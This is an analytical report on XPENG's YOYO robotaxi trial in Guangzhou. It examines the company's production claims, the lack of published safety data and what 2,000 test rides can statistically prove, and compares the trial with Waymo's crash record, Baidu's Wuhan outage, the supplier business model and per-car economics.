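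Many Chinese carmakers use lidar, and EVMagz reported in 2026 that it was still spreading among cars priced above 150,000 yuan (about $22,000). He Xiaopeng nevertheless argued that cars no longer need it, while his colleague Liu Xianming said the choice depends on each company's technology and that consumers care about how the system performs in practice. According to Gasgoo's *XPENG's He Xiaopeng*, the success of XPENG's approach depends on how VLA 2.0 copes with extreme weather, darkness and complex conditions. XPENG has published the least evidence for these conditions.

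Tesla provides the best evidence in XPENG's favour. Some of its Austin robotaxis run without a supervisor, and Electrek describes the two companies' strategies as similar, with no lidar or high-definition maps. A camera-based robotaxi service can therefore run without a supervisor, at least in one city. But Tesla's cars use different software, and Austin has different weather and far fewer electric scooters than Guangzhou. On the present evidence, I think XPENG's design can work in good conditions, but it is reasonable to doubt whether it can offer a full service in bad ones.

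### "China's first mass-produced robotaxi"

Pony.ai and WeRide each already had more than 1,000 robotaxis before May 2026. XPENG's claim about its first production robotaxi, which Electrek's headline called "a China first", could be misread to mean that nobody in China had mass-produced a robotaxi before then.

XPENG's full wording is much narrower. It claimed the first mass production of a robotaxi in China by "an automaker" through "full-stack, in-house development". The Chinese version that 郑 gives has the same limits and adds 前装量产, meaning the factory installs the self-driving equipment as it builds the car. XPENG's English release awkwardly translates this as "pre-assembled".

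Each part of this description excludes somebody:

| Words in the claim | Who they exclude |
|---|---|
| In China | Tesla, which designs its own chips, software and cars and builds the Cybercab in Texas |
| Automaker | Baidu and Pony.ai, which use other companies' vehicles |
| Full-stack, in-house | Toyota's robotaxi, with Pony.ai's driving system; Geely's EVA Cab, with Nvidia chips |
| Factory-fitted | Ordinary cars that a company converts afterwards |
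| Mass-produced | Prototypes and small test fleets |

The EVA Cab was also too late for the title, since Geely planned to deploy it in 2027. Monika repeated XPENG's claim in October without the word "automaker". This makes little difference, because a company that doesn't make cars can hardly develop a whole car in-house.

XPENG's description of the robotaxi as "entirely" in-house is an exaggeration if taken literally. The steer-by-wire system comes from Bosch, according to Electrek, and XPENG designs its chips but has no factory to make them. XPENG probably means that it developed the vehicle, the driving computer and the software, which are the main parts that set a robotaxi apart. XPENG has not said how many robotaxis it has built, so "mass-produced" describes its production method rather than a known quantity. *Xpeng robotaxi rolls off the production line* (Leggett, 2026) sensibly attributed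 the claim to the company.

The claim, with all its qualifiers, is probably true. It matters mainly for XPENG's costs, since a company that makes its own chips and cars doesn't have to pay Nvidia or another carmaker for them. Passengers gain little from this, because a car with Bosch steering, Nvidia chips and another company's software could drive just as well.

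## What evidence of safety there is

XPENG has not published how far its robotaxis have driven, how often a person had to take control, or how many crashes they have had. Those figures are needed to work out how often a YOYO car would crash in Guangzhou, which the tests in XPENG's research papers can't show.

| Evidence | What is public |
|---|---|
| Passenger rides | More than 2,000, by XPENG employees |
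| Distance driven | Nothing |
| Takeovers | Nothing |
| Crashes and injuries | Nothing |
| Closed-course test | A pass, without scores or a list of scenarios |
| Road tests with an empty driver's seat | A permit from August 2026, without results |

The August permit only allowed XPENG to start remote tests, although Gasgoo made them sound like an exam when it wrote in October that the car had "passed remote testing".

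The closest thing to a takeover figure is from February, when Internet Info Agency reported that VLA 2.0 had increased the average distance between driver interventions on complex narrow roads 13-fold. That figure describes XPENG's driver assistance, not its robotaxi service, and it doesn't include the starting distance, so it is unclear whether the improvement is impressive. An increase from 1 kilometre to 13, for example, would still leave the driver intervening on most trips across town.

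Monika's list of the data XPENG plans to collect in the demonstration phase includes no measure of safety. XPENG almost certainly records takeovers and crashes anyway, because its engineers could hardly improve the software without that data, but the public can't see the records.

The lack of reported harm is also weak evidence of safety. In the OECD's *Xpeng Begins Mass Production of AI-Powered Robotaxis in China*, an automated monitor classed the robotaxi as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported any harm. That was in May, two months before the first employee rides, and a minor crash in a small trial might never reach the news.

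### What 2,000 rides can prove

The calculation below assumes that none of the first 2,000 rides had a crash bad enough for somebody to call the police. XPENG has not published the number of such crashes, so the calculation is only an illustration.

Let *p* be the chance of a serious event on one ride. If *p* is the same for every ride and the rides are independent, the chance of 2,000 rides without an event is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰. By convention, statisticians set the upper limit for *p* at the value that would make this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.0015, or about 3/2,000. Dividing three by the number of trials to estimate this limit is called the rule of three.

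So even after 2,000 rides without a serious event, the true rate could be as high as one in 667 rides. If the average ride was 10 kilometres, also an assumption, the cars covered 20,000 kilometres with passengers, and the rate could be as high as about one serious event per 6,700 kilometres.

Human drivers in four American cities and their surroundings had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. That is roughly one per 400,000 kilometres, or about a sixtieth of the highest rate consistent with the clean rides.

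An average driver at that rate would have a 95% chance of covering 20,000 kilometres without a police-reported crash. A driver who crashed ten times as often would still have a 60% chance. A crash-free record over this distance would therefore rule out a terrible system, but would not distinguish a good driver from a bad one.

XPENG would need about 1.2 million kilometres, or 120,000 rides, without such a crash to bring the limit down to the human rate. At 35 rides a day, the top of the range for its employee trial, that would take more than nine years. Crashes with a serious injury or death are rarer, so showing that their rate is no higher than the human one would take even longer. Waymo, Alphabet's American robotaxi company, puts the human rate at 0.21 per million miles, or one per 7.7 million kilometres. XPENG would need about 2.3 million rides without one to bring the limit down to that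 rate, which would take 180 years at 35 rides a day. A thousand cars giving 20 rides a day each could complete that many in four months.

These are American rates, and Guangzhou's could be higher or lower. The calculation also leaves out other sources of uncertainty. Safety operators may have prevented crashes during the employee rides. XPENG released a new version of its driving model in August, and if the robotaxis received it, the rides tested two different systems. XPENG's cars have been on public roads since January, and the kilometres they drove without passengers would add to the evidence if the company published them.

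### Takeovers, crashes and test tracks

Because crashes are so rare, companies often count takeovers instead. A small fleet can collect hundreds of them in a few weeks.

Guangzhou has itself set targets for the distance automated vehicles drive between takeovers. In December 2023, the city's industry bureau (广州市工业和信息化局, 2023) published a catalogue of demonstration projects with technical targets for each. Automated ride-hailing cars with data links to the road were to average at least 40 kilometres between takeovers and drive themselves for at least 90% of their total distance. The takeover target was 20 kilometres for shuttles and 10 kilometres for small delivery or patrol vehicles. These project targets are three years old and were not conditions for a permit.

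They are also low for a car without an operator. At one takeover every 40 kilometres, XPENG's assumed 20,000 kilometres would include 500 takeovers, or one for every four rides. The same catalogue set a stricter target for cars that park themselves in a garage, which had to succeed without a takeover at least 99.9% of the time. Even 2,000 faultless rides would not prove that level of reliability, since they would only show a success rate above 99.85%.

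A company can easily improve its takeover figures without improving the car. A takeover to avoid hitting a child counts the same as one made because the car has waited too long behind a rubbish lorry. If the company tells its operators to be more patient, the distance between takeovers increases, but the danger may increase too. Moving the cars to wider, quieter roads also increases this distance. Once the cars run without an operator on board, the company must instead count calls for remote help and cars that staff had to rescue.

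Crashes per million kilometres are closer to what passengers care about, but people disagree about what counts as a crash. American rules require robotaxi operators to report even minor contacts that most drivers wouldn't remember. In 41% of the vehicle-to-vehicle and single-vehicle crashes Waymo reported, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that human drivers don't report about a third of their injury crashes to the police. Comparing robotaxi operators' reports directly with police records therefore makes robotaxis look worse than they are.

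Other distortions make driverless cars look safer than they are. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined 2,450 automated-vehicle crashes that operators had reported to NHTSA. In 52% of the driverless crashes, the car had no passenger, so fewer people could get hurt. Among the more serious crashes from 2021 to 2024, somebody was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference.

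Jang also found that towing, normally a sign of a bad crash, is a poor guide to severity here. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Operators tow a robotaxi whenever it can't start driving itself again, even if it has only a scratch. Companies also record driverless cars differently. Waymo enters "none" for the driver, while Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. A search for "none" in the 2021–2024 data returned 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

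The operators also write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model read them to decide which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model agreed in only 7. Even when instructed to consider only the contact, it tended to follow the company's framing. XPENG's announcements are harder to check because there are no recorded points of contact to compare them with.

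Dangerous situations are rare on the road, but examiners can stage them on a closed course and put every car through the same ones. In 2022 the G9 was tested on 31 scenarios. A city presents many more, and a company that knows the test scenarios in advance can prepare for them. A pass shows that the car can handle those scenarios, but it doesn't show how often the car will meet others.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, ran a more demanding test at the University of Michigan, partly in simulation and partly on a test track. They tested Autoware.Universe, a free, downloadable Level 4 driving system. It had only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 530 kilometres, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average driver. They also found previously unknown unsafe situations. The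 results illustrate how little the Level 4 label guarantees. They also give XPENG's rides some value as evidence, because a system with that crash rate would have crashed around 37 times in 20,000 kilometres if no operator had stepped in.

### Waymo's crash record

A large driverless fleet can provide strong evidence of safety. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million kilometres) without a human driver, more than 20,000 times the distance assumed for XPENG's passenger rides.

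The most useful independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh et al., 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers. To exclude minor bumps, Teoh and colleagues read the description of each driverless crash and kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They then compared Waymo's rate of these crashes per mile with that of human drivers in the same places and years.

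| Type of crash | Waymo, per million km | Human drivers, per million km | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to police | 0.80 | 2.52 | −68% | IIHS |
| Any injury | 0.42 | 2.34 | −82% | Waymo |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.18 | 1.00 | −82% | Waymo |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.13 | −95% | Waymo |

Teoh and colleagues analyzed 64 driverless crashes over about 50 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. An average driver would have had about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would greatly change the result.

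Waymo's figures cover five times as many miles. They build on a method that its researchers described in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the list of crashes it counted, so other researchers can check them against the federal data. By its count, Waymo's vehicles had about 3 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58, which is a large gap even allowing for some generous choices in the method.

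The human crash rate depends heavily on location. Waymo estimates that human drivers are in 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. It therefore adjusts the human rate to match the parts of each city where its cars do most of their driving. Without this adjustment, an operator whose cars ran only in a quiet suburb could appear safer than drivers across the whole city without driving any better. XPENG would need the same adjustment because YOYO began in only part of Guangzhou.

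Waymo's advantage over human drivers also varies by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had 404. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end crashes, where Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. Many of these were probably caused by another driver hitting the Waymo from behind, which its software can do only so much to prevent. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle.

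The IIHS study has limits that matter for XPENG. It covered only Waymo, because no other company had published enough mileage. Waymo did not use motorways during the study period, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A citywide service in Guangzhou would need such roads.

Waymo's cars use lidar and detailed maps, so their record isn't evidence that XPENG's camera-based cars are safe. It does show that driverless cars can be much safer than human drivers in a real city, and what data a company has to publish for outsiders to judge its cars' safety. Baidu's Apollo Go cars have driven far enough for a similar comparison, covering more than 240 million kilometres without a driver on board by mid-2026, according to 金融科技日报 (2026), in *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*. Calculating their crash rate also requires a count of their crashes.

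### The night Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars began stopping in the road in Wuhan, the central Chinese city where Baidu ran its largest driverless service. *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, put the number at more than 100, citing Chinese media. Wuhan's traffic police said that a system fault was the likely cause, that passengers had got out safely and that nobody was hurt.

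In one passenger's account, which 金融科技日报 reprints, the car juddered as it set off, turned a corner, then stopped and did not move again. The screen showed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button and within seconds reached an employee, who blamed a network fault and offered a refund. The door opened normally, and the passenger walked away.

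*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026) reports that one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and that neither the emergency button nor the phone on the back-seat screen brought help. It also mentions several rear-end collisions, as does the Korean newspaper report *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (전자신문, 2026). These accounts don't contradict the police notice, since a collision can damage a car without injuring anyone.

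The cause is less certain than some of the coverage suggests. 数智研究社 states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, so they stopped where they were. This fits what the passenger heard about a network fault. But neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the details by late July, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (Bloomberg, in The Star, 2026). Baidu still had not done so in early September.

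If the explanation is right, the cars entered a supposedly safe state as designed, and the problem was the choice of that state. Stopping in the lane may be acceptable for one car on a side street, but on an elevated ring road at night it leaves passengers in front of fast traffic with no pavement to walk to.

### The pause in new permits

Baidu stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan the next day. On 14 April the ministries responsible for industry, police and transport told local authorities across the country to inspect their road tests and demonstration services, strengthen supervision and improve their emergency response, according to gov.cn's *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026). That text refers only to "recent safety events", but Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026) explicitly links the instructions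 to Wuhan.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles. Companies could keep running the cars they had, but they could not add more, start new trials or expand to another city. The inspections are a matter of public record, but the evidence for the freeze comes mainly from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. According to the same Bloomberg report, regulators had also held back approvals for several months from late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs.

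Bloomberg reported on 24 July that the national review had ended in late June and that some cities were gradually issuing permits again. One of the first permits went to Momenta, a Chinese developer of driving software, for trials in Shenzhen. In Wuhan, residents had been filming Baidu's cars on the streets since early July, and some of the cars had safety drivers inside. By August, passengers could book rides in a few districts outside the crowded centre, though some in Caidian district waited a long time without getting a car.

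XPENG obtained its road-testing permit in January, before the Wuhan stoppage, and announced its next two in August and October, after the reported freeze had ended. Guangzhou officials therefore knew what had happened in Wuhan when they approved the citywide service, and they had just been through a review of their own. They may well have asked XPENG what its cars do when they lose their connection, but neither the city nor the company has published an answer.

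### Failures that stop every car at once

Crash statistics would miss most of the harm in Wuhan. If nobody was hurt, the injury rate doesn't include 100 cars blocking the main roads or a passenger trapped for two hours. The cars failed together because they depended on something they shared, which isn't the kind of driving mistake that a closed-course test would reveal.

Sharing makes a large fleet behave differently from a small one. If each robotaxi broke down once in 1,000 hours of service, independently of the others, a fleet of 1,000 would have about one breakdown an hour. If a crew needed half an hour to clear each car from the road, two crews could easily cope.

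If a server fault stopped all 1,000 cars within a minute, the same two crews, clearing four cars an hour between them, would need more than ten days to remove them all. They could clear a fleet of ten in two and a half hours. A larger fleet doesn't make the fault more frequent, but every added car makes its consequences worse. The consequences can grow faster than the fleet, because cars stopped on several main roads create jams that delay recovery crews and ambulances.

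Control room staff face the same problem. One employee can look after many cars only if the cars need help at different times, and most passengers will have to wait if all the cars need it at once.

A lost data link is only one possible cause. A faulty software update can reach every car overnight. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action and Waymo cars stopped in the street, according to 金融科技日报's article on Wuhan. This happened even though Waymo has an excellent crash record. A summer storm over all of Guangzhou could have a similar effect on a camera-based fleet if all the cars detect that visibility is too poor to drive.

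Operators can limit the damage by sending updates to a few cars first, spreading the fleet across several servers and, above all, making sure each car can leave the traffic lane without outside help. In June, drafters finished a mandatory national safety standard that requires a car's onboard system to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance, 数智研究社 reported. The final text, GB 44721-2026, covers remote assistance, according to TechNode. It applies to Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles from 1 July 2027 and requires manufacturers to run simulation, field and road tests during development, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

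XPENG wants to carry passengers without a safety operator in 2027, which could be before or after the standard takes effect. In the meantime, engineers can use its small trial to cut the data link of a single YOYO car on an elevated road, with an operator on board, and see whether it drives to the next exit or stops in the lane. But a trial with a few cars can't show whether XPENG's servers, control room and recovery crews would cope with several hundred stopped cars, and the employee rides didn't test that.

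## XPENG as a supplier of robotaxis to other operators

XPENG will probably not own the YOYO cars if several hundred of them ever run in one city. On the first-quarter results call, He Xiaopeng told investors that the company would concentrate on the product, take a commission from its partners and stay out of operations, according to Statementdog's transcript, *Xpeng Inc (XPEV) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The October announcement is slightly less strict, ruling out only large-scale fleet operations, which leaves room for the trial in Guangzhou.

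### Selling the car or keeping the fares

A company that owns its robotaxis has to buy them before it earns anything. A thousand cars at 350,000 yuan (about $52,000) each would cost 350 million yuan, and the company would also need chargers, depots and staff in every city. It keeps the fares, less its running costs, but bears the loss if the cars stand idle.

Under XPENG's plan, a local partner would run the service and bear most of that risk. XPENG would earn money from hardware sales, technology services and a share of the commission on rides. It has not published prices for the robotaxi or the software, or the percentage it would take from each ride.

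XPENG's accounts show why it would like to sell more than cars. In the third quarter of 2026, its car business had a gross margin of 13.1%, meaning that about 13 yuan of every 100 in sales remained after the direct costs of the cars. *小鹏营收交付双增 盈利仍待规模兑现* (北京商报, 2026) also gives an overall gross margin of 18.9% and revenue of 2.65 billion yuan (about $400 million) from services and other sources. These figures imply a margin of about 66% on services and other sources, but that category includes parts and accessories, so the margin on technology alone could be different.

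XPENG already has one large technology customer, Volkswagen, which pays it for research and development, but this income is uneven. XPENG's overall margin fell by 1.8 percentage points from the second quarter to the third, partly because Volkswagen's project had no milestone as large as the previous one, according to *小鹏集团三季度净亏8.7亿元，机器人明年将进门店试用* (孙, 2026). Commission on rides would be steadier if the partners' cars stayed busy.

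Pony.ai, which runs its own service in China, is moving towards a similar model abroad. 杨 (2026) explains in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* that its partners buy the cars and Pony.ai collects licence fees for as long as the cars are in use. 每经网 reported that a ride-hailing platform finds the passengers and a local company maintains the fleet. The main difference is that Pony.ai puts its driving system into other companies' cars, while XPENG would supply both the car and the system.

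Pony.ai's results also show a weakness of supplying cars to other operators. Its product revenue grew by 124.5% and its service revenue by 66% in the first nine months of 2026, mainly because it delivered cars to partners, according to *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (潮涌AI, 2026). Each car sale brings in money only once, and a partner that gets too few ride orders won't buy more cars. The income from the partner's existing cars will also be disappointing. XPENG would face the same problem, even though its partners would own the idle cars.

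### Why a supplier needs a trial

A firm considering buying 200 robotaxis will want to know how many rides each car can give in a day, how many cleaners and remote staff the fleet needs, and what happens when a passenger leaves a door open. XPENG can't learn this from its consumer cars, because their owners clean them, charge them and shut the doors.

Monika lists the trial's measures as vehicle use, dispatch efficiency, service costs and fleet management, and these affect one another. For example, a car that gives 20 rides in a 16-hour day and waits five minutes for each passenger would spend 100 minutes waiting, about a tenth of the day. Moving a pick-up point away from a crowded bus stop could shorten the wait and leave time for another ride or two. Sending the nearest car usually saves time too, but not if that car is about to run out of charge.

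Unusual events are harder to measure because each is rare. A passenger may fall asleep and not get out, or the police may close the street at the destination. A human taxi driver handles these without a written procedure, but a robotaxi operator needs to decide in advance whether the software, a remote employee or someone in a van should respond. XPENG can test these procedures near its engineers and factory, which is much easier than testing them for the first time in a partner's city.

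The trial can show fairly soon whether the process works, but its early figures will be a poor guide to a partner's profits. A few cars spread over a large area drive further to reach each passenger than a dense fleet would. People with invitation codes may ride out of curiosity rather than need. An operator in the car can solve problems that would otherwise take up a remote employee's time.

### One car's income and costs for a day

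XPENG has not published YOYO's costs. Pony.ai is the best local comparison. It obtained a demonstration-operation licence in Guangzhou in April 2026 and now serves a connected area of more than 1,000 square kilometres there, according to its results announcement, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

Pony.ai's announcement doesn't give fare income per car, but its robotaxi revenue, 119 million yuan in the third quarter, gives a rough upper limit. The fleet grew from about 1,975 cars to 2,768 during the quarter, so revenue averaged about 545 yuan (about $81) per car per day. Part of that revenue came from selling cars to partners, so fare income per car must have been lower.

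The account below assumes that a car earns 500 yuan a day in fares, from 20 rides of 10 kilometres at 25 yuan each. The car also drives 50 kilometres a day without passengers and operates for 16 hours. The 350,000 yuan price for the car is based on the first-quarter call, where He Xiaopeng said the top version of the consumer GX cost more than that. The robotaxi's price could be quite different. All the other inputs in the table are assumptions.

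| Item | How the amount arises | No operator in the car, yuan | Operator in the car, yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fares | 20 rides at 25 yuan | +500 | +500 |
| Depreciation | 350,000 yuan over five years, no resale value | −192 | −192 |
| Electricity | 50 kWh at 1 yuan | −50 | −50 |
| Cleaning and maintenance | Flat daily amount | −60 | −60 |
| Insurance | 15,000 yuan a year | −41 | −41 |
| Remote and roadside staff | One person per ten cars, two shifts at 350 yuan | −70 | −70 |
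| Safety operator | Two shifts at 350 yuan | 0 | −700 |
| **Result** | | **+87** | **−613** |

The safety operator costs more than everything else combined and turns a small profit into a large loss. More rides wouldn't eliminate the loss. Each extra ride adds 22.50 yuan after electricity, so a car breaks even at 17 rides a day without an operator and 48 with one. Fitting 48 rides into a 16-hour day would allow 20 minutes for each, but a 10-kilometre ride at an average of 25 km/h takes 24 minutes. Even at 28 rides, the peak WeRide reached in China, the car with an operator would lose 433 yuan a day.

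A good safety record can reduce insurance costs. After its latest renewal, Pony.ai pays about 40% as much per car as the owner of a human-driven taxi, down from about 50% in 2025. XPENG has no comparable record to show an insurer, so the table uses an assumed premium for an ordinary taxi. A discount like Pony.ai's would save about 25 yuan a day.

The profit of 87 yuan a day could easily become a loss. If the average fare fell from 25 yuan to 20, the car would lose 13 yuan a day. The table doesn't include any commission, so on these assumptions a Guangzhou partner that bought a GX at the consumer price would lose the same amount if XPENG and a booking platform together took 20% of its fares.

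A cheaper car would leave the partner with considerably more money. He told investors that XPENG would launch an economy robotaxi in 2027 and could fit the Level 4 equipment to its other models, including the cheaper MONA series. If the car cost 150,000 yuan, depreciation would fall to 82 yuan a day, and the partner would keep 97 yuan after the same 20% commission. XPENG has since announced a robotaxi called YOYO01 for 2027, which may be this economy model.

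XPENG could eventually earn more from commission than from selling the car. At its average margin, it would make a gross profit of about 46,000 yuan on a 350,000-yuan car. Ten percent of the fares in the example would bring in about 91,000 yuan over five years. XPENG therefore has a strong interest in how well its partners run the cars.

Pony.ai's cars in Guangzhou, and later those in Shenzhen, began to cover their costs, but 潮涌AI notes that this calculation leaves out head-office research, launches in new cities and expansion abroad. If every car in Pony.ai's fleet at the end of September had made a profit of 87 yuan a day for the whole quarter, the total would have been about 22 million yuan, or some 4% of the company's operating expenses. These company-wide expenses are the best argument for XPENG's approach, since it can spread the cost of its driving model over hundreds of thousands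 of consumer cars.

### Amap and the unnamed European platforms

XPENG has not named any company that has agreed to buy its robotaxis or run a fleet of them. Its one named service partner is Amap. Global China EV reported that when XPENG announced the partnership in November 2025, it planned for passengers to book robotaxis through Amap, including outside mainland China. Amap would not necessarily own, charge or clean the cars.

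XPENG's October announcement, as published by 闫, doesn't mention Amap, and YOYO passengers have been booking through XPENG's own mini-program. The two companies may be waiting until the service is large enough. It is unclear whether they have a binding contract, and XPENG has not announced when bookings through Amap will start.

XPENG's 2023 partnership with Didi on a platform for robotaxi operations is a reason for caution. Three years later, Didi is testing its own robotaxis in Guangzhou and has no announced part in YOYO. XPENG plans to offer a software development kit that would let other booking companies connect their apps to its cars without a separate project for each one.

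XPENG is still negotiating in Europe. At the Paris Motor Show in October 2026, He said the company was in detailed talks with several leading ride-hailing platforms, 凤凰网科技 reported. By 20 November the talks were "advanced", according to a Portuguese press text published by Barros (2026) in *XPENG autorizada a operar robotáxis autónomos na China*. XPENG has not named the platforms or announced a contract, a city or a number of cars.

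Pony.ai is further ahead there. 杨 writes that Uber and other partners have "committed" to deploying more than 4,000 cars, but Pony.ai's own announcement describes the same cars as a pipeline still under negotiation, so some may never be deployed. Pony.ai does have a paid service in Zagreb, which had covered more than 200,000 kilometres and completed several thousand rides by the end of October.

### Robotaxis in XPENG's third-quarter results

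黄's account of XPENG's quarterly results of 16 November gives no fleet size for the robotaxi business and no separate revenue or costs. XPENG spent 2.85 billion yuan (about $425 million) on research and development that quarter, 17.5% more than a year earlier. That sum also covers new car models, chips and humanoid robots, so it doesn't show how much XPENG is spending on robotaxis.

The lack of a revenue figure is unsurprising, since management had declined to forecast robotaxi revenue a year earlier and expected only a limited contribution in the short term, according to Statementdog's *Xpeng Inc (XPEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). At 1 yuan a ride, 2,000 test rides would have generated about $300 in revenue.

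He Xiaopeng's immediate financial goal is for the car business to make a profit and generate cash, partly to pay for robotaxis and robots. XPENG had 45.4 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments, including time deposits, at the end of September. That is about 16 times its quarterly research spending, though it also has to pay for factories, sales and any further losses. XPENG could afford a fleet of a thousand robotaxis, so it seems to have chosen to be a supplier because of risk and returns rather than a shortage of money.

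XPENG has become somewhat more cautious about its timeline. In August, it planned to expand the business with partners across important cities in China and abroad in 2027, but its November schedule puts large-scale expansion in 2028. EconoTimes' *XPeng Targets 2027 Global Robotaxi Launch Amid Overseas Expansion* (2026) has a more ambitious headline, but a small first service abroad in 2027 would fit both the headline and the November schedule.

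### A dirty lens and three companies

In Guangzhou, XPENG builds the car, develops the software and runs the trial. Under the supplier model, a passenger might book through one company and ride in a car owned by another, while XPENG's software drives it.

Suppose such a car hits a cyclist because mud covers one of its cameras. The fleet company's crew should have cleaned the lens that morning, and XPENG's software should have detected the blurred image and stopped the car. Each company could reasonably blame the other, and much of the evidence would be in the car's records, which XPENG understands far better than its partner. Before buying the cars, a careful partner would want a contract that guarantees it and its insurer access to those records.

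XPENG supplies both the vehicle and the driving software, which removes one possible dispute. If the brakes respond late in a Toyota with Pony.ai's driving system, the two companies may disagree over whether the vehicle or the software was at fault. XPENG's partner would have only one company to deal with.

XPENG would continue to update the cars' software after selling them, which complicates its relationship with partners. A new version that makes the cars stop more often would reduce the partner's fares, but delaying an update may leave the partner running cars with a fault that XPENG has already corrected. The companies would have to agree on who decides on updates, who pays for lost rides when XPENG takes the cars off the road, and whose employees watch the cars remotely. XPENG has its own remote platform but has not explained whether partners would staff it.

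A contract between XPENG and an operator can determine which company finally pays for an accident, but a cyclist injured by a robotaxi is not bound by it and can rely on local law. Hangzhou's draft rules would make the supplier and the licensed operator jointly responsible to third parties. The European Union's new product liability directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A cyclist there could therefore claim against XPENG for a defect in the driving system even if a local firm ran the car. If XPENG sold the fleet, it would no longer bear the cost of idle cars, but it would still be responsible for how they drive.

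### Taking Guangzhou's experience abroad

XPENG's driving model may transfer abroad more easily than its business. On the August call, He Xiaopeng reported that VLA 2.0 had performed nearly as well on German city streets as in China, with almost no extra local training data. If so, XPENG is benefiting from its decision to do without detailed maps. But this was the company's own assessment, without figures, and it concerned driver assistance. The European approval that XPENG hopes for in the first half of 2027 is also for driver assistance, so it would not let a partner run cars without a driver.

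Some lessons from Guangzhou should be useful almost anywhere, such as how often a car needs cleaning or which instructions passengers misunderstand. Others depend on local conditions. The kind of pick-up point that works outside a Guangzhou office tower may be illegal on a narrow street in Lisbon. In Britain, the car would need to drive on the left, and XPENG has trained its model mainly on Chinese traffic.

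Prices differ too, which helps explain why XPENG wants to expand abroad first. If fares and every cost except the car itself were three times as high as in the example, the daily profit without an operator would rise from 87 yuan to 645, because depreciation would stay the same. With an operator in the car, the daily loss would grow from 613 yuan to 1,455. WeRide's results are consistent with the case without an operator. *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (红星资本局, 2026) reports that WeRide's foreign business has a higher margin and brought in almost 46% of its revenue in the third quarter.

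A foreign partner's profits would therefore depend heavily on how soon the local authorities let it remove the operator. Pony.ai had been carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in Guangzhou for more than two years when it opened its Zagreb service in April 2026, but it did not begin driverless rides there until September, and then only for invited passengers. XPENG would apply with a much shorter record, so the most useful thing it could bring from Guangzhou is a long period of driverless service with published results.
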